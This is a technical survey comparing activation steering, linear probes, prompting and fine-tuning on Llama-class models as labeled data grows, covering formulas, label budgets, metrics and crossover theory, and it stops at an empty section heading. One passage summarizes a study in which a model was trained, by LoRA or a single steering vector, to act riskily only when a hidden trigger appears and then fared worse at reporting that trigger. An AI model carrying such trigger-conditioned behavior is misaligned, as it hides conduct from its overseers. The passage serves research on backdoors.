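# Activation steering, linear probes and fine-tuning compared as labeled data grows

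## The methods, and what counts as labeled data

Activation steering, linear probing and fine-tuning all use labeled examples with a large language model, a program that continues text one piece at a time. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal computation to push its behavior one way. A linear probe detects a behavior from that computation without changing it. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes the model itself. The best method may depend on how many labeled examples are available. A company that wants to catch a rare kind of misuse may have ten real cases, while the maker of a chat assistant may have many thousands of graded answers.

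### Layers, activations and weights

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens (the attention step), runs the result through a small network (the feed-forward block, or MLP), and adds its output to the list that came in. An activation, written $h$, is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. The model uses the last token's activation at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it to the input, and repeats the process.

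The weights are the numbers that govern these steps, and most of them are in large matrices that multiply the activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for every text. The worked example is Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each feed-forward block expands the activations to 14,336 numbers, and its last matrix reduces them to 4,096 again.

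Prompting intervenes on a model's input, steering on its activations, and fine-tuning on its weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing the starting point of a path across it, and steering to deflecting that path.

### Prompting, the baseline without labels

The simplest way to change a model's behavior is to ask for the change in a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing control methods, gives a language model the description of a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and has it write an instruction meant to make another model mention the concept. The instruction is then placed before the user's request. Prompting requires no labeled data, which makes it a demanding baseline, since a method that uses a hundred labels ought to outperform it.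 It also adds little computation. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) estimates that a prompt of up to 400 tokens adds well under 1 percent once the whole context reaches a few thousand tokens.

Prompting can use uncounted labels. Solved examples in the prompt are labeled data, and so are the held-out test questions an engineer uses to choose the best wording. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) found that prompts chosen without held-out questions were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate at recalling facts than the best prompts chosen with them.

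### Steering vectors

Steering replaces an activation by a shifted one:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the steering vector, a fixed direction with as many entries as the activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Steering adds $\alpha d$ to the activation at a chosen layer each time the model processes a token, and the later layers use the altered activation. The weights don't change, so removing this step restores the original model.

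Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation steering in its current form under the name activation addition. They credit work from 2022 that searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, which is slower. Their method needs a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They run both through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then multiply the difference by a strength and add it to the model's activations while it processes the user's prompt. They choose the layer and the strength by trial and error.

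Two words differ in many ways besides the intended one, and a vector from one pair contains all of them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of contrastive pairs, meaning pairs of texts that differ in the target property and little else. Each of theirs consisted of one multiple-choice question, once with the answer letter that shows the behavior and once with the letter that shows its opposite. With $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ for the activations at the two letters of pair $i$,

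$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

The question is the same on both sides, so most of what it contributes cancels.

For texts that do not come in pairs, one can average the activations over all texts with the property and subtract the average over all texts without it. This is called the difference of means. On paired data, it exactly equals the average of the differences within pairs, so pairing helps only through the choice of texts.

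A steering vector can also come from a classifier. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, extract directions in three ways: by difference of means, from the weights of a logistic classifier, and from a recursive feature machine, a more flexible classifier that they boil down to one dominant direction. They rescale each direction to length 1, so that $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the push, and they steer at all layers at once. Their own contribution, CLAS, makes the strength depend on the text:

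$$h \leftarrow h + (c \cdot [h\ 1])\,d$$

The direction $d$ stays fixed, and a second trained list $c$ turns each activation into its own strength.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier on activations. For a yes/no property it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of weights as long as the activation, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To build one, a researcher runs labeled texts through the model, saves the activations at some layer, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

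Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave probes their name in work on image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and they made sure the measurement never influenced the network. They also pointed out that fitting a probe is a convex problem, so the optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

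Each token in a text has its own activation, so a probe that classifies whole texts needs a rule for choosing or combining activations. Hsu and colleagues use only the last token, while the AxBench detectors score every token and pool the scores. A difference of means can also act as a detector, without any fitting, by scoring each activation $h$ as $h \cdot d$. The same vector can therefore be used for both detection and steering, though a vector that detects a behavior well may not produce it well.

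### Fine-tuning: all the weights, LoRA and ReFT

Fine-tuning starts from written completions, each a prompt $x$ with a response $y$ that the model should have given, and adjusts some set of numbers $\theta$ so as to make those responses more probable, token by token:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The variants differ in what $\theta$ contains. In full fine-tuning, the oldest approach and standard since the first large pre-trained networks, it contains every weight of the model. The drawback is that each new behavior requires storing a new copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calculates that each copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes.

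Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of added or selected numbers. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced, leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ turns $k$ numbers into $m$ numbers, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, sometimes 1. Training begins with $B$ at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$, and the model runs exactly as fast as the original. On GPT-3, with rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer, the file for a new behavior shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

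ReFT, short for representation fine-tuning, trains an edit of the activations and leaves all weights alone. *ReFT* (2024) introduced it in two forms. The main one, LoReFT, is

$$h \leftarrow h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

where $R$ and $W$ each have $r$ rows. At rank 1 the steps are easy to follow: $Rh$ measures how much of one learned direction the activation contains, the formula removes that amount, and it puts in the amount $Wh + b$ instead. The simpler form, DiReFT, skips the removal and computes $h + W_2^{\top}(W_1h + b)$. In the original design the edit applies to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. Hsu and colleagues apply DiReFT to every token.

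The methods' formulas are more alike than their names suggest. DiReFT at rank 1 adds a fixed direction, $W_2$, with a strength that depends on the activation. CLAS has the same form, but it takes the direction from a classifier and trains only the strength, whereas DiReFT trains both on completions. Rank-1 LoRA on the last feed-forward matrix also adds a fixed direction with a varying strength, computed from the 14,336 activations inside the block. AxBench includes a plain steering vector, $h + d$, that is trained on completions, so you can't tell from a method's name alone what data it needs.

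### How many numbers each method fits

A steering vector at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. For each matrix that LoRA adapts, it trains as many numbers as the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). Hsu and colleagues put rank-1 LoRA on the last feed-forward matrix of every layer, which makes 32 × (14,336 + 4,096) = 589,824 numbers.

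Full fine-tuning trains about 8.03 billion weights, calculated from the model configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). The model has separate input and output tables, each with 4,096 weights for every one of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 1.05 billion weights together. Each of the 32 layers has about 42 million attention weights and 176 million weights in its three feed-forward matrices, which adds 6.98 billion.

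| Method | Where it acts | Numbers fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | input text | 0 |
| Steering vector | one layer | 4,096, plus the strength |
| Linear probe | one layer | 4,097 |
| DiReFT or CLAS, rank 1 | 32 layers | 262,176 |
| LoRA, rank 1, last feed-forward matrix | 32 layers | 589,824 |
| Full fine-tuning | whole model | about 8.03 billion |

Full fine-tuning adjusts nearly two million times as many parameters as fitting a single steering vector, so one would expect the steering vector to work better when labeled data is scarce.

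### Four kinds of label

The easiest label to produce is a yes/no tag on an existing text, such as whether a message asks for help with a crime. Linear probes and differences of means need only this kind of label. A person can tag a short text in seconds, and sometimes the source already provides the tag. In one task from Hsu and colleagues, the prompts with the property ask for a programming solution in C++ and those without it ask for one in Python.

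A contrastive pair takes more care, because someone has to find or write two texts that match in everything but the intended difference. Panickssery and colleagues took most of their pairs from existing multiple-choice tests, where the texts match automatically, and had GPT-4 write new questions for hallucination and refusal. The two texts in a multiple-choice pair also differ in the answer letter, "A" or "B", so if "A" were always the desired answer, the vector would partly encode the letter.

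LoRA, ReFT and full fine-tuning train on written completions. Hsu and colleagues note that a completion costs far more than a tag, since someone must write the whole response. A completion also carries more information, because the training objective sums over every token. A hundred completions of 200 tokens supply 20,000 prediction targets, though heavily correlated ones, compared with 100 from a hundred tags. Completions have become much cheaper where another model can write them. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini generate their examples at less than $0.00006 each, so 144 of them cost under a cent. This doesn't work when no available model shows the behavior reliably, or when only an expert can tell a good response from a bad one.

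A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses, and a judgment about which is better. As Ostermann and colleagues describe, reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these judgments to train a reward model, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization trains on the pairs without a reward model. A preference pair looks like a contrastive pair, but its two responses may differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, and the label does not indicate which difference mattered.

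### What "100 examples" means

Wu and colleagues gave their methods 144 examples per concept, of which 72 express the concept and 72 do not. A difference of means uses all 144. The fine-tuning methods discard the 72 negatives because they train the model to imitate responses that express the concept. The steering methods also need a steering strength, which the benchmark selects by trying 14 values on five instructions per concept and having a judge model grade the results. This adds 70 graded outputs per concept that are not counted in the 144.

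The imbalance is reversed in the experiments of Hsu and colleagues. For nine of their eleven tasks, CLAS gets 200 tags to find its direction and 10 completions to train its strength, while LoRA and ReFT get only the 10 completions. This can accurately be called a fair comparison at 10 completions, since tags take little effort to produce, or an uneven one at 210 labels against 10. The first description is more useful to someone who has many tagged messages and no time to write responses.

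The label budget of a method is the number of all labeled examples it uses, including those used to choose its layer, its strength or any other setting. Perez and colleagues argued for counting this way. They said that a method tuned on validation examples should be compared with methods that can train on the training and validation examples together. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, picked their steering layer by its effect on the same 50 held-out questions that they used to measure steering, so those 50 belong in the budget, and the measured effect at that layer is probably somewhat too high. There is no accepted way to convert between tags and completions, so a budget that mixes them is best stated by kind, as "200 tags and 10 completions".

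The crossover point is the label budget at which one method starts to outperform another. Suppose, with invented figures, that steering succeeds on 60 percent of prompts with 10 examples and 65 percent with 1,000, while LoRA rises from 40 to 85 percent. The crossover point is then somewhere between 10 and 1,000 examples. A test at one budget can show only which method performs better at that budget. The two performance curves may also cross twice or never, and where they cross depends on how one counts labels and measures performance.

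### How researchers score the methods

For control, the basic measure is task success, the share of outputs that show the target behavior. Outputs are scored by exact match when a task has one right answer, and by a second language model otherwise. Hsu and colleagues score each output between 0 and 1 on 50 test prompts per task. At a true success rate of 80 percent, the standard error is almost 6 points, so small gaps on a single task are weak evidence of a real difference. Panickssery and colleagues also report the probability that the model assigns to the answer letter matching the behavior. This measure is more sensitive but less informative about how the model writes when it isn't choosing between lettered answers.

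A model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" could still score well on success. Coherence measures whether the output remains fluent and still responds to the request. It matters most for steering, because steering too strongly degrades the text. The AxBench judge gives each output 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the three scores. An output that scores 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 0 for fluency therefore gets 0 overall, while the arithmetic mean would be 1.33.

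Detectors give each text a score, and the usual summary of their performance is the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is convenient for research because it doesn't require choosing a score threshold for raising an alarm. It is incomplete for deployment, where someone has to choose that threshold and almost all traffic is harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million messages are harmful. A detector that flags 90 of them, along with 1 percent of the harmless messages, raises about 10,000 false alarms.

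Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positives a detector catches when its threshold is set so that only a stated share of negatives, say 1 percent, triggers an alarm. Two detectors with the same AUC can differ widely on this measure. A detector that ranks 90 percent of positives above every negative, and scores the rest at random among the negatives, has an AUC of 0.95 and catches about 90 percent of positives at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Another that ranks 5 percent of negatives above every positive, and the other negatives below them all, also has an AUC of 0.95 but catches no positives at that rate.

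Wu and colleagues make positives rare by adding 3,600 negatives to each test set, so that only about 1 percent of texts are positive. They report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of alarms that are correct, and choose the threshold that maximizes it, which also requires labels. Setting a threshold for a strict false-positive rate requires more labels, because a rate of 0.1 percent among 1,000 negatives corresponds to a single text, far too few to set the threshold reliably. A detector that needs only a handful of positives for training may therefore still need many thousands of negatives before deployment, although ordinary traffic can supply most of them if the behavior is rare enough.

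## Theory and toy models: why the ranking should change with data

A method that fits many parameters can do more than one that fits few, but it needs more data to fit them well. This trade-off between bias and variance is the main reason to expect steering to perform better with few labels and fine-tuning with many. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on research at the groups KASL and UCL DARK, lists low data use among the attractions of steering and calls for a theory of when steering is preferable to fine-tuning.

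### Two error curves and where they cross

A method's error has two parts. The floor, $b$, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because the method cannot express the right solution. The rest comes from fitting to a finite sample, and for many estimators it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labeled examples. If $a$ is the constant of proportionality (the slope), then steering and fine-tuning have errors

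$$E_s(n) = b_s + \frac{a_s}{n}, \qquad E_f(n) = b_f + \frac{a_f}{n}$$

At the crossover point the two errors are equal, so $b_s - b_f = (a_f - a_s)/n$, and therefore

$$n^* = \frac{a_f - a_s}{b_s - b_f}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that steering has a floor of 0.20 and a slope of 1, and fine-tuning has a floor of 0.05 and a slope of 10. Then $n^* = 9/0.15 = 60$.

| Labeled examples | Steering error | Fine-tuning error |
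|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

With 10 examples, the formula gives an error of 1.05 for fine-tuning, but a failure rate can't exceed 1. The $1/n$ form describes a learning curve only after the error has begun to fall.

The curves do not cross if one method has both the lower floor and the lower slope, since $n^*$ is then negative. They also do not cross if the floors are equal and the slopes differ. A positive $n^*$ doesn't matter in practice if it exceeds the number of labels anyone could collect. Two curves of this form cross at most once, so if measured curves crossed twice, at least one of the errors would have to follow some other law.

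The crossover's location is much less certain than the order of the methods on either side of it. If steering's floor were 0.10 instead of 0.20, $n^*$ would triple to 180. With the original figures, if both estimation errors shrank with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, the crossover would be at $60^2 = 3{,}600$ examples.

The number of fitted parameters is a poor guide to the slope. In textbook linear regression the estimation error is proportional to that number, yet Llama-3.1-8B can be fully fine-tuned with a few thousand examples. This is possible because fine-tuning starts from a working model and changes the weights only slightly. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that full fine-tuning consistently outperformed parameter-efficient methods even with extremely few examples, and without overfitting. The weight change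 in each transformer block had a length of only 0.01 to 0.07. Full fine-tuning might therefore have a much smaller slope than its parameter count suggests, and the crossover with steering might come early.

### How a difference of means sharpens

For the difference of means one can work out the estimation error directly. Assume that each activation is the mean of its class plus random noise, and that the noise has variance 1 in each of the 4,096 directions. Let the true difference between the class means have length 10. Averaging over $n$ positives leaves a noise variance of $1/n$ per direction, and subtracting the average of $n$ negatives adds another $1/n$. The estimated vector is then the true difference plus an error with a squared length of about $4{,}096 \times 2/n = 8{,}192/n$. In so many dimensions a random error is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so by Pythagoras the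 cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{10}{\sqrt{100 + 8{,}192/n}}$$

A cosine of 1 means a perfect direction and 0 an unrelated one. The formula gives 0.33 at $n = 10$, 0.74 at $n = 100$ and 0.96 at $n = 1{,}000$. The misdirected share of the vector's squared length is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, which is close to $82/n$ once $n$ is in the hundreds. This is the $a/n$ term of the error model, with no floor yet.

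When the cosine is 0.33, steering an activation by 10 in the right direction also moves it by about 29 in directions unrelated to the property. At $n = 1{,}000$, this unwanted movement falls to about 3. How much harm it does depends on how strongly the later layers react to it, which the calculation leaves out.

Under the same assumptions, noise in the vector harms detection far less than it harms steering. With $n = 10$ examples per class, the vector is rather noisy for steering, but new positives still score on average 3.3 standard deviations above new negatives along it, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.99. The noise spreads over thousands of directions, and their contributions to a new text's score largely cancel.

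The company with ten real cases of misuse can't make up for the missing positives by adding ordinary traffic as negatives. With 10 positives and unlimited negatives, the squared error is still $4{,}096/10 \approx 410$, and the cosine rises only from 0.33 to 0.44.

Equal noise in all directions is the least realistic assumption here. The topic, length and language of a text each shift its activation along different directions, some much more than others. The length of the error depends only on the total variance, so the trace of the noise covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the sum of the variances) replaces 4,096. But when a few directions hold most of the variance, the error also concentrates there. It then varies more from one sample to the next and falls in directions to which the model probably does react. Contrastive pairs cancel much of this noise. The problem is worse when topic correlates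 with the label, for example if all the harmful messages in the training set are about chemistry. The difference of means then contains a chemistry component that no amount of similar data removes, which raises the floor.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved the $1/n$ rate without assuming equal noise. A concept activation vector is the direction along which a linear classifier separates examples of a concept from random examples. They held the concept examples fixed and increased the number of random examples, $N$. For a difference of means, the variance of the vector is exactly the trace of the noise covariance divided by $N$. For logistic regression, they showed that the variance also declines as $1/N$ when $N$ is large. They then tested image, table, text and image-text models, computing 50 vectors at each value of $N$ from 10 to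 300. The variance fell roughly as predicted in all of them, though the constant factor depended on the layer and on fitting details.

A vector can be stable and still be wrong, for example if it has a chemistry component. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that one measure stayed noisy after the vector had settled, namely the share of inputs for which a small move along the vector raises the model's score for a given class. Inputs with almost no sensitivity to the vector keep flipping between yes and no, however precise the vector becomes. A steering success rate based on yes/no judgments could have the same problem if many prompts are borderline.

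### What a fixed vector cannot do

More data brings a steering vector closer to the best fixed vector, but even that vector may not be good enough. Suppose that an activation stores an object's color along three perpendicular directions, for red, green and blue, and that the goal is to make every object blue. This requires removing the red component from red objects and the green component from green ones, then adding a blue component to both. One fixed vector cannot do this because it makes the same change to every activation. The difference of means adds blue and subtracts half of red and half of green, so a red object ends up fully blue, half red and minus half green. An edit that measures the current color and replaces it with blue, as LoReFT can, handles both objects exactly, but it has to learn three directions instead of one.

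Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024), in *Steering Clear*, tested this trade-off in a small artificial system, a classifier that assigns several labels to each input. They compared steering vectors with more expressive adapters, some of which involve projections, and made the task harder in three ways:

- They packed more features into the same number of activation dimensions.
- They steered more attributes at once.
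- They let the steered attribute take more possible values, as in the color example.

Steering vectors did worse as the tasks became more complex, while the expressive adapters did poorly only when data was scarce. With little data, steering vectors usually outperformed the adapters, whatever the complexity of the task. Greater complexity raised the error floor for steering vectors but left the adapters' floor about the same. The crossover argument depends on this pattern, and the toy system shows it with everything else controlled.

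A closely related toy study, *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering*, used the same kind of classifier and an adapter that adds a vector depending linearly on the activation. The adapter outperformed fixed vectors when the activation space was tight or the required transformation was complex, but it used data less efficiently on easy tasks.

Neither study includes a language model, and both use only categorical attributes, whereas a property like politeness comes in degrees. Krasheninnikov and Krueger also note that their setup leaves out superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Many researchers believe that language models do this on a large scale. If dense packing hurts fixed vectors even in the toy system, superposition would probably hurt them too, though later layers in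 a real model may remove some of the interference. The studies support the existence of a crossover, but their sample sizes don't transfer to a model with 4,096-dimensional activations.

### Which weight updates steering can imitate

The floor of steering also depends on where in the layer it acts. In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, Adila and Cooper asked which changes to a model's weights can be reproduced by changing its activations. They worked to first order, keeping terms proportional to a small change and dropping higher powers.

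In Llama and most other current models, the feed-forward block has three matrices. Two of them, $W_g$ and $W_u$, expand the input $h$. The block passes the first result through a curved function $\phi$, multiplies it by the second entry by entry (written $\odot$), and compresses the product with $W_d$:

$$y = W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

Fine-tuning changes all three matrices by small amounts $\Delta W_g$, $\Delta W_u$ and $\Delta W_d$. To first order, the output changes by

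$$\Delta y_{\text{tune}} \approx (\Delta W_d)\, m + W_d\left[\,p \odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + q \odot (\Delta W_u\, h)\right]$$

where $p = \phi'(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$ and $q = \phi(W_g h)$. If one instead leaves the weights alone and adds a small vector $\delta$ to the block's input, the output changes by

$$\Delta y_{\text{steer}} \approx W_d\left[\,p \odot (W_g\, \delta) + q \odot (W_u\, \delta)\right]$$

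The bracketed parts have the same structure, so steering before the feed-forward block can imitate updates to $W_g$ and $W_u$ if some $\delta$ satisfies both $W_g\delta \approx \Delta W_g h$ and $W_u\delta \approx \Delta W_u h$. In Llama-3.1-8B, that means 28,672 conditions on the 4,096 entries of $\delta$, so an exact match would be a coincidence. The steering formula also has no term corresponding to $(\Delta W_d)m$, the effect of retraining the last matrix. Some $\delta$ might still produce the right output for one token, but a usable method needs a simple rule for choosing $\delta$ that works for all tokens.

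Steering after the feed-forward block changes $y$ directly. If the vector could be chosen freely for each token, steering could reproduce any change to $y$, including the effect of $\Delta W_d$. A low-rank edit of $y$, such as ReFT's formula applied at this point, can approximate updates to $W_d$ within its few learned directions. It can approximate updates to the other two matrices only as far as their effects are roughly linear in $y$.

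The layer adds $y$ to a list that arrives separately, through the skip connection, and that also contains the output of the attention step. Editing $y$ alone can't change that list. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the size of $y$ is 40 to 70 percent of that of the whole layer output, depending on the layer. They conclude that steering after the feed-forward block misses at least 30 percent of what fine-tuning changes. This doesn't quite follow, because the percentages are based on the sizes of activations, and fine-tuning may change $y$ and the list in different proportions.

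Their preferred site is after the whole block, once the layer has completed its sum, where the edit can depend on everything the layer passes on. In a model like Llama, the choice between the last two sites matters only for edits that depend on the activation. A fixed vector has the same effect at either site, since adding a constant before or after a sum gives the same result.

A linear edit and a weight update can change a layer's output in different ways. The output is $x + F(x)$, where $x$ comes through the skip connection and $F(x)$ from the feed-forward block. Retraining the block's last matrix can reweight $F(x)$ but leaves $x$ as it is. A linear edit after the block acts on the sum, so it usually cannot treat $x$ and $F(x)$ separately. Adila and colleagues showed that using both methods together can express almost any linear mixture of $x$ and $F(x)$, which neither method can do alone.

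They then trained low-rank edits after every block and compared them with full fine-tuning on six question-answering, mathematics and list-processing benchmarks. LoRA and ReFT both had rank 8. The low-rank edits had 0.04 percent as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning, and LoRA had about ten times as many as the edits. The table lists average accuracy relative to full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

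| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Low-rank edit after each block | One fixed vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The edit does better than LoRA on the two small models but worse on Qwen3-4B. Its large advantage over ReFT may come partly from ReFT's tighter constraints on its matrices, rather than from the site alone. In a test of instruction following, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 52,000 examples and compared with GPT-4 Turbo. It won 11.3 percent of comparisons with the edit, 11.5 percent with full fine-tuning and 10.5 percent with LoRA. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the differences are too small to rank the three methods.

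The last column of the table is the most relevant to the crossover. One trained vector per layer came within 5 points of full fine-tuning on average, and within 2 points on Llama-3.1-8B. If these gaps reflect the difference in floors, that difference is much smaller than the 15 points in the invented example. With a difference of 3 points and the same invented slopes, the crossover would move from 60 examples to 300. But the gap varied widely. On Qwen3-4B, the fixed vectors lost almost 12 points on ListOps, a test of nested list operations, and nothing on grade-school mathematics. The vectors were also trained on completions at every layer, so a difference of means at one layer could have a considerably higher floor. Adila and colleagues did not vary the amount of data, so the slopes are unknown.

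In an earlier experiment in their post, Adila and Cooper took the exact difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of the original, and fitted the best linear rule for predicting it from the original activation. A model steered by this rule matched the fine-tuned model's output probabilities no better than ReFT did, and often slightly worse. Yet linear edits trained directly on the task were nearly as accurate as fine-tuning. Presumably these edits solve the task in a different way, without reproducing the fine-tuned model's activations at each layer.

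### Fine-tuning that amounts to one vector

Sometimes fine-tuning learns little more than a steering vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases where fine-tuning generalizes surprisingly far. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities. The model could then name the real city, although no training example named it. In another, it learned to choose the risky option in a range of scenarios and afterwards described itself as risk-seeking. In a third, they trained it on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and asked it to describe the function.

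They trained LoRA at rank 64 on a single layer and recorded the vector it added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the added vectors lay along one line, although LoRA could have added a different vector to each token. Used as an ordinary steering vector on the function task, this direction reproduced part of LoRA's effect, but its results varied more and generalized less well. Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on all three tasks.

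For tasks like these, the two methods have about equal floors, so there is no reason to expect a crossover. More capacity even did harm, as LoRA on all layers almost completely failed the generalization tests for cities and functions, while LoRA on one layer passed many of them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the one-layer version avoided overfitting.

In a fourth task, the model had to act riskily only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and safely otherwise. Adding the same vector to the last token of every prompt produced this conditional behavior almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. The paper's tentative explanation is that the vector changes the attention step so that it picks up the trigger if there is one, and the rest of the model supplies the condition. But when asked whether it had such a trigger, the model did worse with either the vector or LoRA than it did untrained.

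The study also undermines the idea of a single true direction. Vectors from different training runs on the same function worked even though they had low cosine similarity with one another and with the obvious candidate (the activation for the real concept minus the activation for its codename). A low cosine with a reference vector is therefore weak evidence that a trained steering vector will fail. The estimation example above applies only to vectors built by averaging.

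### Probes against fine-tuning under distribution shift

For detection, the classic theoretical comparison comes from image classification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares a linear probe on a frozen network with full fine-tuning of the same network, testing each on inputs like the training data and on inputs from a different source.

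Kumar and colleagues analyzed a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = v \cdot Bx$. Pretraining sets the feature matrix $B$, while the output weights $v$ start random. A probe trains only $v$. Fine-tuning trains both, and each update to $B$ is a combination of the training inputs. Features therefore change along directions that occur in the training data and stay the same along all others. As $v$ adapts to the changed features, it no longer fits inputs from a new source that use the unchanged directions. They proved that if the pretrained features are perfect, the probe has zero error on the new source and fine-tuning has a positive error at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't remove the error.

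In their experiments, fine-tuning averaged 85.1 percent accuracy on familiar inputs and the probe 82.9. On ten shifted datasets the order reversed, with 59.3 percent for fine-tuning and 66.2 for the probe. When both were trained on satellite images of North America, fine-tuning led by 7 points on that region but trailed by almost 5 on Africa and Europe. The training sets had between 20,000 and over a million images, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Fine-tuning had the higher error floor on shifted data, and more images of North America would not have restored its lead. For familiar inputs, they cite 2019 work by Kornblith and colleagues in which the crossover came much earlier, with fine-tuning ahead on all 11 datasets beyond about 30 examples per class.

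The reversal depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. When the features were weaker or the new source was very similar, fine-tuning did better on both kinds of input. The mechanism also depends on $v$ being randomly initialized. A language model fine-tuned on completions keeps its trained output layer, so the theorem applies better to fine-tuned detectors with a new output layer than to fine-tuning for control.

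Kumar and colleagues proposed training the probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model. The output weights then need little correction, and the features moved 10 to 100 times less than in fine-tuning alone. The combination averaged 85.7 percent accuracy on familiar inputs and 68.9 percent on shifted ones, better than either method alone. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extended the analysis to transformers and LoRA. It attributes the smaller change in features to probing, which leaves predictions nearly correct and makes the output weights larger.

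In later experiments, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found that probing first only delayed the distortion, which ended up comparable to that of full fine-tuning and was large enough to hurt test performance. The paper studies a different remedy, smaller learning rates for the inner layers than for the outer ones. It also restates that probes suit small datasets but can't learn a task that needs features the network lacks.

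*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the error of fine-tuning a very simple type of linear network as a function of the amount of data, the task and the initial weights. It finds a general tension between relying on pretrained features and learning new ones, with an intermediate regime that does some of both. Which regime generalizes best depends on how the new task relates to the pretraining task, and the relative size of the initial weights in different layers helps determine which regime training enters. Two people who fine-tune the same model on the same data could therefore get different slopes and crossover points because they scaled the layers' initial weights differently, a choice neither would consider part of the method.

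## Experiments that vary the number of examples

The theory predicts a crossover but not where it occurs, so finding it requires training the competing methods on the same tasks with several amounts of labeled data. Hsu and colleagues used 10, 100 and 450 written completions to compare LoRA and ReFT with CLAS, their method for adapting the steering strength to the text. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compared LoRA with steering on truthful question answering. The results for LoRA differed. It gained 12 to 19 points between 10 and 100 completions in the first study, but in the second it trailed steering at every training set size and damaged the model more as the set grew.

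### Contextual steering against LoRA and ReFT

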